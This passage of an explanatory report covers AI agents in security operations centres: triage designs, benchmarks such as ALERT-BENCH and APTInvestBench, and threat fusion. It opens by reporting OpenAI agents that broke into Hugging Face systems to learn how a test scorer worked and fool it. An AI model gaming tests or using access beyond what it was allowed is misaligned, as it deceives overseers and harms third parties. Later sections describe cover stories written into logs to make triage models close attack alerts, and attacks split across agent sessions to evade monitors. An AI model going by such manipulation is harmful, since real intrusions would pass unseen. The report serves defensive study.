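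The evidence looked like theft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's first account also said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

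The victim would have found this motive very hard to guess. The agents weren't after money, state secrets or disruption. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. To work out what an intruder could gain from the break-in, an analyst would have had to imagine one with a false belief about a test at another company.

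METR had evidence that a SOC almost never gets, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, so their conclusion about the motive is still a judgment.

### Do most defenders need to know?

A common objection to identifying attackers is that a company only needs to remove the intruder, whoever it is. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found they had already been revoked.

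TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) replies that policymakers need attribution for sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy. This is a good reason for governments to investigate, but not much of one for an ordinary company. A better reason for companies is that containment may protect only one victim or stop only one attempt. The agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after losing access to Hugging Face, and Volt Typhoon returned to the same organizations for years.

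The objection is strongest when it concerns the attacker's name. The payroll company can usually manage without the name, but the attacker's aim could determine whether it halts the next payroll run. Suppose a halt would cost $20,000 and prevent a loss of $500,000 if the attacker plans to divert the payments. The company should halt the run if the probability of diversion is above 4%, because 4% of $500,000 is $20,000. An analyst who puts the probability at 30% doesn't need to be more certain before recommending a halt. Further investigation before payday is worthwhile only if it could bring the estimate below 4%, for example by showing that the attacker wanted one employee's address.

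## AI triage by separate task agents and by single investigators

Most alerts need only a quick verdict, and AI agents now supply many of those verdicts. A SOC can give each agent a single job, such as sorting reported phishing emails, judging alerts or writing detection rules. Alternatively, it can hand an alert to one agent that chooses its own searches until it reaches a verdict.

In the payroll case, a phishing agent would examine Tuesday's email and a triage agent would examine Thursday's login. The triage agent would have no information about the email unless somebody passed on the phishing agent's findings. A single investigator that started from the login could search the clerk's computer, find the unfamiliar program and trace it back to the email, but it could also close the alert after one search.

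Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike sell AI agents for SOCs. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and tests new features in its own SOC, has published a detailed account of how its agents work. It advertises its AlertZero product as "four agents, one job each".

### What Elastic's agents may read, decide and do

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes three agents that run one after another in Elastic's SOC. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes two functions that customers can use. The table shows the three agents first.

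| Agent or function | Reads | Decides | Does without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Finder | The alert, the rule's investigation guide, details about the employee, past cases | Whether the alert fits a pattern | Passes on its findings |
| L1 Investigation | Those findings, the guide, the alert, and any logs it queries | The verdict and how confident to be | Runs queries |
| Summarizer | The other two agents' output and the guide | How to word the summary | Writes a comment for the analysts |
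| Security alert analysis | The alert, related alerts, and how earlier ones ended | True positive, false positive or inconclusive | Adds a note, and closes some alerts if the customer allows it |
| Attack Discovery | Open alerts, details about users and machines, raw logs | Which alerts belong to one attack | Investigates and drafts detection rules |

The customer decides which rules send alerts to the analysis function. Automatic closing is off by default. When it is on, the function closes only alerts it classifies as false positives with a confidence above the customer's threshold. An analyst must approve any detection rule that Attack Discovery drafts. Elastic advises customers to start with notes, compare them with their analysts' verdicts, and monitor missed attacks more closely than queue length. Elastic's own SOC lets AI close 12% of cases, according to Musquez.

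The Pattern Finder and the Summarizer are clearly bounded components because they have no tools and work only from what they receive. Malicious text in the data therefore can't make the Pattern Finder run a query, but it could still distort the findings that the agent passes on. Musquez goes too far in arguing that this design prevents such text from overriding the agent's behavior.

The investigation agent has more freedom. It follows the guide that a detection engineer wrote for the rule, but uses general instructions and its own judgment where the guide doesn't help.

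Elastic uses ordinary software instead of AI for questions that need the same query every time, which is faster and cheaper. Fixed queries also close obvious false positives before they reach an agent. Elastic says an investigation that took an analyst 30 minutes now takes under three.

### How Elastic's accuracy rose from 60% to 92%

At first, Elastic's agents had little more than the current alert to work from, and their verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading an incorrect one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

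Elastic then gave the agents more context without changing the model. They now receive the investigation guide and details from the personnel system, such as whether the employee joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90. They also see how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days, including cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose to 92%. The improvement fits the earlier evidence that benign triggers are hard to recognize without knowledge of the organization.

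However, a verdict counts as "correct" here if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case, which the analyst chooses with the AI's verdict on screen. Analysts can also press a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the notes and closes the case. If the agent and the analyst both mistake an attack for normal activity, the verdict still counts as correct.

The 92% also doesn't show how many attacks the agents miss. Musquez gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called every one of those alerts a false positive would be right 96% of the time and would miss both true positives. The Pattern Finder's instructions tell it to treat the analysts' past verdicts as the truth, so it could also repeat their mistakes.

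### Specialists compared with one agent that has many skills

Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compares the two designs on cost and consistency. In the first, a fixed workflow sends an alert to an initial triage agent. If that agent is uncertain, the workflow calls specialist agents, such as one for Mac computers, which have step-by-step instructions. In the second, a single agent has a library of 14 written methods, called skills, and decides when to load them.

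A Windows investigation cost $0.69 with specialists and $3.42 with the single agent. Jewitt also sent four Mac alerts through both designs. The averages were:

| | Mac specialist | Single agent with 14 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens | 43,333 | 346,767 |
| Cost | $0.23 | $1.65 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Traced which program started which | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

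The single agent used more than half its calls to decide what to do, and those calls gathered no evidence. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, so an extra call for deliberation has to process more text as the investigation continues.

Jewitt compared the designs on only four alerts and chose ones that needed a single skill, which suits a specialist. Each design handled each alert only once, so differences between the alerts may explain some of the single agent's inconsistency. The comparison doesn't cover whether the verdicts were right. Jewitt still recommends the single agent when an analyst is leading an investigation that may change direction, for instance from a Mac to a suspicious login.

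The specialists don't work entirely separately either. A Final Review agent reads all their findings and writes the verdict.

### Five single-agent methods on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues measured missed attacks directly with ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for any other information it needed, and either closed or escalated the alert.

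The study tested five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. All of them used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers in one pass | 40% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
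| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70% |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most and used over 33,000. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of these failures, since an agent that closed every alert would be right 82% of the time while missing every attack.

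The five methods often missed different attacks. A SOC could therefore run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did. This would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also escalate 143 benign ones, and analysts would have to review 27% of all alerts.

### Empty searches and self-review

An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search would probably have found something in a real attack. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong computer. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts followed an investigation that had found no records.

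This is a correlation, and alerts with few related records may be harder to judge for other reasons. Comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct offers some further evidence. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct seems to have judged the evidence almost as well, but it ended up with no evidence more often.

The agents didn't search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. The average number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions. Four of the five methods found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

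Reviewing their own work made the agents less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, of which 16 became right and 79 became wrong. It mostly escalated benign alerts that it had been about to close. In 74 of the 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

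### How AIDA divides an investigation

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA that gives the reviewing to separate agents. It handles each alert in rounds:

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites its evidence.
2. The Executor runs each search. It is ordinary software without a language model, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
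3. The Adversary checks the verdict against the evidence but can't see the Strategist's private reasoning. It can point out a contradiction or name evidence that is still missing.
4. The Judge decides whether to escalate or close the alert, or asks for another round. There can be at most three.

The agents all share a record called the Investigation Ledger, which keeps every search result, verdict and objection. The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can close an alert if it has a positive reason to think the activity was benign, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

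In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist attributed the logins to a script using a stolen password. The Adversary replied that all the logins came from one internal address, that none had failed, and that a mail program could have been reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than any of the five methods, but attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, and only 12 of its 230 escalations were benign. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

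Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11. At that price, the supercomputing center with almost 13,800 alerts a day would pay about $1,500 a day.

### Which part of AIDA reduced the misses

The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time correctly stopping the escalation of a benign alert. It never overturned a Strategist decision to close an alert that was a real attack.

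Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles one at a time and tested the results on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack.

| Roles | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

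The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the other roles reduced false escalations from five to one. With so few alerts, only the benefit of adding the Judge to the Strategist and Adversary was statistically significant.

So the division of roles probably isn't the main reason AIDA missed fewer attacks than the five methods. The Strategist's instructions may matter more. It is told that closing an attack alert is the more serious mistake, that an empty search doesn't prove the activity was benign, and that the alert itself may be the only trace of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues don't report how well the five methods perform with the same warnings. If a single agent with better instructions did about as well, a SOC would need the other roles mainly to reduce false escalations.

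### How hard were the alerts?

The attack alerts in the main test varied little. In 220 of the 225, the attacker was looking for hidden directories on a web server or for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. All 220 came from two rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have done better than AIDA, missing only five attack alerts and escalating no benign ones. It would do much worse on a real network, where broken links and badly written programs also cause such errors.

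AIDA's results are weaker for the other attack alerts. It missed all three from scans for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained extra permissions, a more serious sign than a scan. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate. Three of AIDA's seven misses may have been unavoidable, because the log line was identical to a harmless one apart from the time and a process number.

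The researchers had also used 170 other alerts from the same staged attack to adjust AIDA's instructions. They later tested it unchanged on a second attack, which included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two of the 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't run the five single-agent methods on that attack.

GPT-4.1 is old, and a newer model might make fewer of these mistakes without any special structure. AIDA works with some other models. Qwen3.5 9B, a small downloadable model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts, so the roles can't make up for a weak model.

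### Finding evidence and citing it on APTInvestBench

After deciding that an alert is real, an agent still has to establish what the attacker did. In APTInvestBench, the September 2026 test by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier, agents on average found enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the provable attack actions but cited enough to prove only 25.0%.

About 70% of the actions need at least two records. If a report cites only one, its statement may be true, but a tier 2 analyst would have to find the rest. The 25.0% therefore measures how much of the attack an analyst could verify from the citations. The agents may have described more of it correctly.

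Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents prove the same actions when the logs change. They removed the separate network logs and considered only actions that the endpoint logs could still prove. The reports no longer proved 35.5% of the actions they had proved with full logs, but they proved enough others that the share of actions with sufficient citations fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%.

An average score can hide this sort of change. If one report on the payroll theft proved only the phishing and another proved only the upload, both would get the same score, but just the second would establish that the company had lost data.

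In 72.7% of the losses, the agent never retrieved enough evidence. In the rest, it retrieved the evidence but left some of it out of the citations. Each comparison uses two separate runs, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a SOC shouldn't assume that an agent will find the same parts of an attack after a change in logging.

### The Splunk BOTS questions

The July 2026 study by Kassianik and colleagues used 31 questions from Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a competition run by Splunk. The questions cover an attack on a website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points.

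The format helps the models a great deal. Each question specifies what to find, and 23 of the 31 came with the answers to earlier questions. A model that answered wrongly received a hint and could try again for fewer points. The questions have also been public since 2017, so models may have seen the answers in training.

Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by taking away all the tools, including access to the logs.

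| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, with earlier answers | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without looking at any log records, probably by remembering the answers or guessing well. Claude Fable 5's score is better evidence that agents can investigate, because it rose from 14.6% to 88.4% when the model could use the tools and see the earlier answers.

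More searching didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls over three attempts at the whole set, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than one percentage point. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money often pays for more searches after an agent has overlooked the important field or step.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, and the scores of the other two GPT-5.6 models fell by similar amounts. The researchers couldn't tell whether the verification, a change at OpenAI or something else was responsible.

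### Why the scores differ so much

The four percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

| Test | The agent starts with | It has to | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's SOC | A live alert and the rule's history | Give a verdict | An analyst agrees | 92% |
| ALERT-BENCH | One alert | Close or escalate it | Escalating an attack alert | 30% to 60% for the five methods, 97% for AIDA |
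| APTInvestBench | Three leads, two of them irrelevant | Reconstruct the attack | Finding enough records to prove an action | 44.3% on average |
| BOTS | A specific question, often with earlier findings | Answer it | Matching the official answer | 93.9% for the best model |

Much of the difference comes from how much of the investigation somebody has already done. A BOTS-style question about the payroll theft might be "Which program connected to the file server on Thursday evening?" Whoever asks this already knows that the connection matters. On ALERT-BENCH, the agent would get the late login and have to decide whether anything was wrong. On APTInvestBench, it would have to find and prove the email, the password theft, the login and the upload.

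APTInvestBench and ALERT-BENCH also score partial success differently. An agent that proved only the password theft and the upload would score 50% on APTInvestBench, though that would be more than enough for a SOC to start responding. On ALERT-BENCH, closing the login alert would count as a miss.

The results also come from different models. The BOTS figure is for the best model in that study, while the 44.3% is an average over 11 models and seven sets of logs. With full logs, the best model on APTInvestBench found enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions. ALERT-BENCH's main results come from a much older model. None of these benchmarks tests the whole process from raw log to response.

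### Narrow roles with a shared record

AIDA's parts nearly pass the four tests for a bounded component. Even the Strategist, which chooses its own searches, can only search the SIEM and propose a verdict, and it must stop after a set number of searches and rounds. AIDA therefore shows that narrow parts can reach good verdicts on single alerts, at least for the kinds of attack it was evaluated on.

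But AIDA's components share their evidence, so the Judge can compare the Strategist's claims with the search results in the ledger. A tier 2 analyst who receives a one-line ticket would have to repeat the searches to do that. AIDA's results therefore aren't evidence that a component could judge an alert from other components' conclusions alone. Elastic's Final Review agent comes closer to doing so, since it works from the specialists' findings, but Jewitt gives no accuracy figures for it.

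Each ledger also covers only one alert. In the payroll case, the ledger for Thursday's login would include Tuesday's alert about saved passwords only if the Strategist looked for it. The Judge would then decide whether the login was part of an attack, but would not have to work out what the attacker wanted.

A shared record can also lead every role to miss the same evidence. The one attack alert that AIDA missed in the second test came from a scan that requested many different web addresses. The Strategist searched only for the address named in the alert, which appeared nowhere else, so it found only the alert it had started with. The Adversary can ask for missing evidence but can't search for it. Both the Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist, and AIDA closed the alert.

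## How errors combine when the stages are joined

When a SOC joins stages, the number of attacks it loses depends on how often each stage fails and on whether the stages fail on the same attacks. For example, all of AIDA's roles missed the same scan because they relied on the same search.

Suppose a security team responds to an attack only after four stages: a rule raises an alert, software ranks it, tier 1 escalates it and tier 2 confirms it. Tested separately, each stage catches 90% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all four stages catch only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of attacks.

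An attack may also give the SOC several chances. If it raises three alerts, and analysts have a 60% chance of recognizing each one, they miss the attack only if they dismiss all three. The chance of catching it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 94%. This also assumes independence, and the two results change in opposite directions without it:

| | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
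| Four stages in a row, each passing on 90% | 66% | 90% |
| Three alerts for one attack, each with a 60% chance | 94% | 60% |

Most SOCs are somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of attacks use a valid password, and analysts dismiss every alert from these attacks as normal activity. To recognize 60% of alerts overall, they must recognize about 86% of the alerts from other attacks. They then catch nearly all of the other attacks but none of the 30%, so they catch about 70% of all attacks instead of 94%.

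The five single-agent methods on ALERT-BENCH tended to miss the same attack alerts. Based on their separate miss rates, about 4% of these alerts would have been missed by all five if their errors were independent, but the actual figure was 12%.

### A simulated company with 26 types of attack

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how errors build up across a whole pipeline. It simulated a company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure but much smaller, with 200 people, 343 laptops and workstations, 166 production machines, and 35 log sources that produce about 415,000 events a day.

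Canale added 26 types of attack, such as an employee misusing emergency access or a service reading far more data than usual. The simulation also included harmless activity that looks similar, such as nightly backups and engineers repairing an outage. Eleven families of pipelines, from simple signatures to language models, processed the same events.

The main measure is recall within an alert budget. It counts the attacks found by going down a pipeline's alerts from the highest score to the lowest until there are more than ten false positives a day.

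| Pipeline | False positives a day | Attacks found in total | Attacks found within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Learned baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions for harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Fusion of weak signals | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Fusion, using the rules with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk spread across linked identities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

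Signatures found the most attacks in total, but even with a budget of 100 false positives a day, they found only 1%. Analysts would run out of time long before they reached most of the real alerts. The table also shows the value of ordinary maintenance, since the correlation rules found nothing within the budget when they had no exceptions.

### How fusion adds up weak signals

Fusion gives each account, computer or service a risk score, r, between 0 and 1. When a detector produces a new signal with weight w, the software updates the score:

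```
r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)
```

This is the calculation for the three alerts again, with weights in place of the 60% chances. A signal's weight also depends on how common it is:

```
w = s ÷ (1 + f/10)

s = the signal's own score
f = how many times a day its rule fires
```

Suppose the late login to the payroll server scores 0.8 and its rule fires ten times a day. Its weight is 0.8 ÷ 2, or 0.4. A few minutes later, the large upload produces a signal with a weight of 0.6. The clerk's account starts at zero, so its risk changes like this:

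- After the login: 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.4) = 0.4
- After the upload: 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The software raises an alert at 0.7, so the two signals together trigger one, although neither would alone. Canale found that a milder discount for common signals produced 290 false positives a day instead of 30, with the same recall.

The discount can also hide attacks. When the simulated employees installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the signal for an unfamiliar program became so common that the discount left it with little weight. Recall for attacks that used new malware fell from 70% to 5%.

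Fusion also quickly reduces the weight of older events, because the risk halves every six hours. If the upload came six hours after the login, the score would reach only 0.68 and there would be no alert. Tuesday's password theft would have almost no effect on the score by Thursday evening. But increasing the half-life from one hour to 24 raised false positives from about 10 to 120 a day, so Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

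The formula treats signals as independent evidence, so several rules triggered by the same harmless event can raise the score too far. The score is useful for ranking alerts, but a score of 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance of an attack.

### Spreading risk across linked identities

In the last pipeline in the table, each signal also adds 40% of its weight to linked identities. A signal with a weight of 0.5 on the clerk's computer would add 0.2 to the clerk's account. The links come from events in which both appear, so unlike a provenance graph, they don't show what caused what. Risk doesn't spread through anything with more than 150 links, such as a shared service that half the company uses.

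Canale tested the effect of spreading by turning it off and leaving the signals and attacks unchanged. For the 121 attacks that left evidence in at least two layers of the company's systems, spreading raised recall within the budget from 62% to 81%. For the 238 attacks confined to one layer, recall rose only from 63% to 66%. This is good evidence that the links themselves help, at least in the simulation.

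Spreading risk creates more work because one attack can raise alerts on every identity it touches. The recommended pipeline opened an average of 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 for fusion without spreading. Fusion also relies on an accurate inventory. When Canale removed the table of who owned each device, the software treated a person and their laptop as unrelated, and false positives rose by 64%.

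### What a language model removes

Canale then sent every alert from fusion to a language model, which could close the ones it judged harmless. An attack counted as erased if the model closed all of that attack's alerts.

| Triage | Attacks that still had an alert (of 73) | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that fusion had found. Fusion found 53% of all attacks and Gemini 4 kept 69% of those, so only 37% reached an analyst. Precision rose from 57% to 88%, so a SOC that measured only precision would think the model was a clear improvement.

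Both models reached the wrong conclusion from real evidence. Neither cited an event that was missing from its records.

Attackers can encourage this by writing a cover story into the logs. For example, they choose the names of their programs and the reasons they give when requesting access. Fixed instructions telling the model to ignore an alert almost never worked. Canale then had another model write plausible explanations and revise them after seeing each verdict. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 cases without a cover story, and it closed 56% of the others within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28, and it closed 17% of the others within four attempts.

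A real intruder usually wouldn't see the verdicts. Most attempts also led the model to classify the activity as malicious, so repeated attempts could expose the attacker.

Training can make a triage model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small model on labeled examples, after which it closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had not seen. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward, increased this to between 43% and 86% over six runs. The reward was:

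| | Close the alert | Send it for review |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | +1 | 0 |
| Attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 40%, although a SOC would normally want someone to check an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. Canale could not confirm that this incentive caused the extra closures, and increasing the penalty for closing attacks had mixed results.

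Errors in triage also carry over into the response. In a simulation, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the software acted on the model's verdicts, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks, and about 2 of its 16 actions a day affected harmless activity.

### A fixed policy in front of the model

The recommended pipeline limits which alerts the model can close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of at least 0.9. The rest go to Gemini 4, which can close an alert only if its reported confidence that the activity is harmless is at least 90%.

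| Test | Attacks | Found before the model | Left after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three simulated worlds | 209 | 127 | 127 (61%) |
| Three fresh worlds | 216 | 128 | 124 (57%) |
| Attack types held out from tuning, in the first three worlds | 81 | 14 | 14 (17%) |

In the first three worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert left. The extra alerts from spreading risk therefore worked like the second and third chances in the opening calculation. Canale tried to hide seven of the 25 attacks with cover stories. The model closed the targeted alert in two of these cases, but both attacks had another alert that the cover story could not affect. In the fresh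 worlds, however, the model erased four of the 23 attacks that its decisions could keep from analysts.

The pipeline loses far more attacks before they reach the model, and the policy can't recover an attack that never raised an alert. The pipeline found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

### Limits of the simulation and results on real logs

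Canale, the study's only author, also wrote the attacks, the rules and the design being tested. The simulated company logs every layer of its systems and has complete tables linking people to devices. It also faces 35 to 49 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for a company of 200 people. With a realistic number of attacks, false positives would take up most of the analysts' day.

The budget is also generous, because Canale used the correct answers to set each threshold where false positives reached ten a day. With thresholds fixed in advance, the best fusion pipeline still found 71% of attacks but exceeded the budget in three of seven worlds. Another pipeline's recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32% when the company and its traffic grew tenfold.

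The results on real logs were poor. One test used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, including 169 cases of activity by a red team playing the attacker. Even with a budget of 100 false positives a day, the pipelines found the red team only once, in an alert that covered 19 of the cases. These logs came from one source and had no identity tables, so fusion had little to combine. On the CADETS data from DARPA, spreading risk found all three labeled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day, and no pipeline found any attack with ten or fewer false positives a day.

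These tests lack the varied logs that the design needs, so they don't refute it. But the 61% figure still has no support from a real company.

### Attacks spread over many AI sessions

People who misuse AI agents can also divide an attack into steps that look harmless alone. Many monitors judge one session, or conversation, at a time, much as a tier 1 analyst judges one alert. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) found that files left by an earlier session can carry an attack forward, so starting a new session may not help.

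*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for such attacks. The model read each session separately, the full log, or a memory of up to 50 messages ranked by how surprising they were. Another model then reworded the suspicious sessions to seem harmless.

| What the model read | Attacks found before rewording (of 26) | Attacks found after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on harmless cases that resembled attacks |
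|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 64% |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 50% |
| The ranked memory | 25 | 19 | 21% |

The full-log reader missed attacks even though it had all the evidence. After rewording, 12 attacks had no session that looked suspicious on its own, and the full-log reader found only five of them. It also missed six attacks that the session-by-session reader caught. Azarafrooz blames the large amount of harmless material around the evidence, since the logs fitted easily into the model's context window.

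The three readers together found 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. If their misses had been independent, they would together have missed fewer than two attacks instead of five. They used the same model, which may have led them to miss the same attacks. The test used synthetic conversations and only 54 scenarios in each version, so the differences between readers are uncertain.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against 30 targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

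Brown and colleagues built a similar attack that divides a hacking task among several user accounts. A standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and adds up the suspicion scores within each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reviews the requests together. This method caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as they added more harmless traffic.

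## Defense split between a company and its security provider

Many organizations share the stages of the pipeline with a security provider. The provider watches for attacks, while the customer owns the computers and suffers any damage. KuppingerCole's *Managed Detection and Response* (2026), a market review, gives the usual reason, which is that many organizations lack skilled staff and can't monitor their systems continuously. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without allowing for holidays and sick leave.

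### Three common arrangements

A managed security provider watches a customer's systems and notifies the customer of anything suspicious. A managed detection and response (MDR) provider may also act, for instance by isolating a computer. In a shared SOC, the company keeps some analysts of its own and the provider covers the remaining hours or tasks. Contracts vary, but the work typically divides like this:

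| | Managed security provider | MDR provider | Shared SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the telemetry? | The provider, for the systems in the contract | Mostly the provider, through EDR software that it manages | The company, which lets the provider search it |
| Who knows the business? | The company | The company | The company's own analysts, who also work on the cases |
| Who may isolate a machine? | The company | The provider, within agreed limits | Either side, depending on the machine |
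| Who answers at night? | The provider watches, but someone at the company has to act | The provider | The provider, with a company manager on call |

A service's label doesn't reliably show what the provider will do. *Managed SOC Providers*, a guide from the security provider ThreatDefence, warns that "managed SOC" can mean either automated alert monitoring with a dashboard or a team that investigates and responds.

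A provider that only notifies its customer is close to being a bounded component. The contract fixes its task and log sources, and its work ends once it sends a notice, which is the only action it can take. The customer then has to weigh the evidence and work out what the attacker wants, even though it may have hired the provider because it lacked people who could do that.

### The payroll alert crosses the boundary

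Suppose the payroll company has hired a provider. At 9 p.m. on Thursday, the late-login rule raises an alert, and an analyst in another city opens it. The analyst can see the account, computer and server, but doesn't know that the clerk went home at six. Only the company knows whether its IT department is moving the payroll records to a new storage service that evening. If the login had come from abroad, only the company would know whether the clerk was traveling.

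A provider that only notifies might email the company's IT department at 9:20, but nobody would read the message until 8:30 the next morning, long after the attacker had uploaded the records. An MDR provider could isolate the clerk's computer at 9:20. This would end the attacker's remote session but may be too late to save the records. In a shared SOC, the provider's analyst could phone the manager on call, who knows that nobody has planned a move.

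A single team also loses information when one tier hands a case to another, but its tier 2 analyst could search the same records as tier 1 and phone the clerk. A provider's analyst may have only one contact at the customer and no permission to question employees.

### Context that never reaches the provider

Magonia's blog post *What Framing Security Alerts as a Binary True or False Positive is* gives an example of missing business context. A provider has a rule that raises an alert whenever someone uses AnyDesk, a remote-access tool. Customer A's IT staff use AnyDesk every day, but Customer B's staff use ConnectWise, so AnyDesk on one of B's computers could belong to an intruder.

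Suppose customer A produces 200 of these alerts a month, all benign, and customer B produces one, from an attack. Across both customers, only 1 alert in 201 comes from an attack, so the rule looks useless. If the provider switches it off for everyone, it misses the intruder at B. An exception for A alone avoids this, though it could hide an intruder there. Magonia recommends counting benign triggers like A's separately from a rule's errors.

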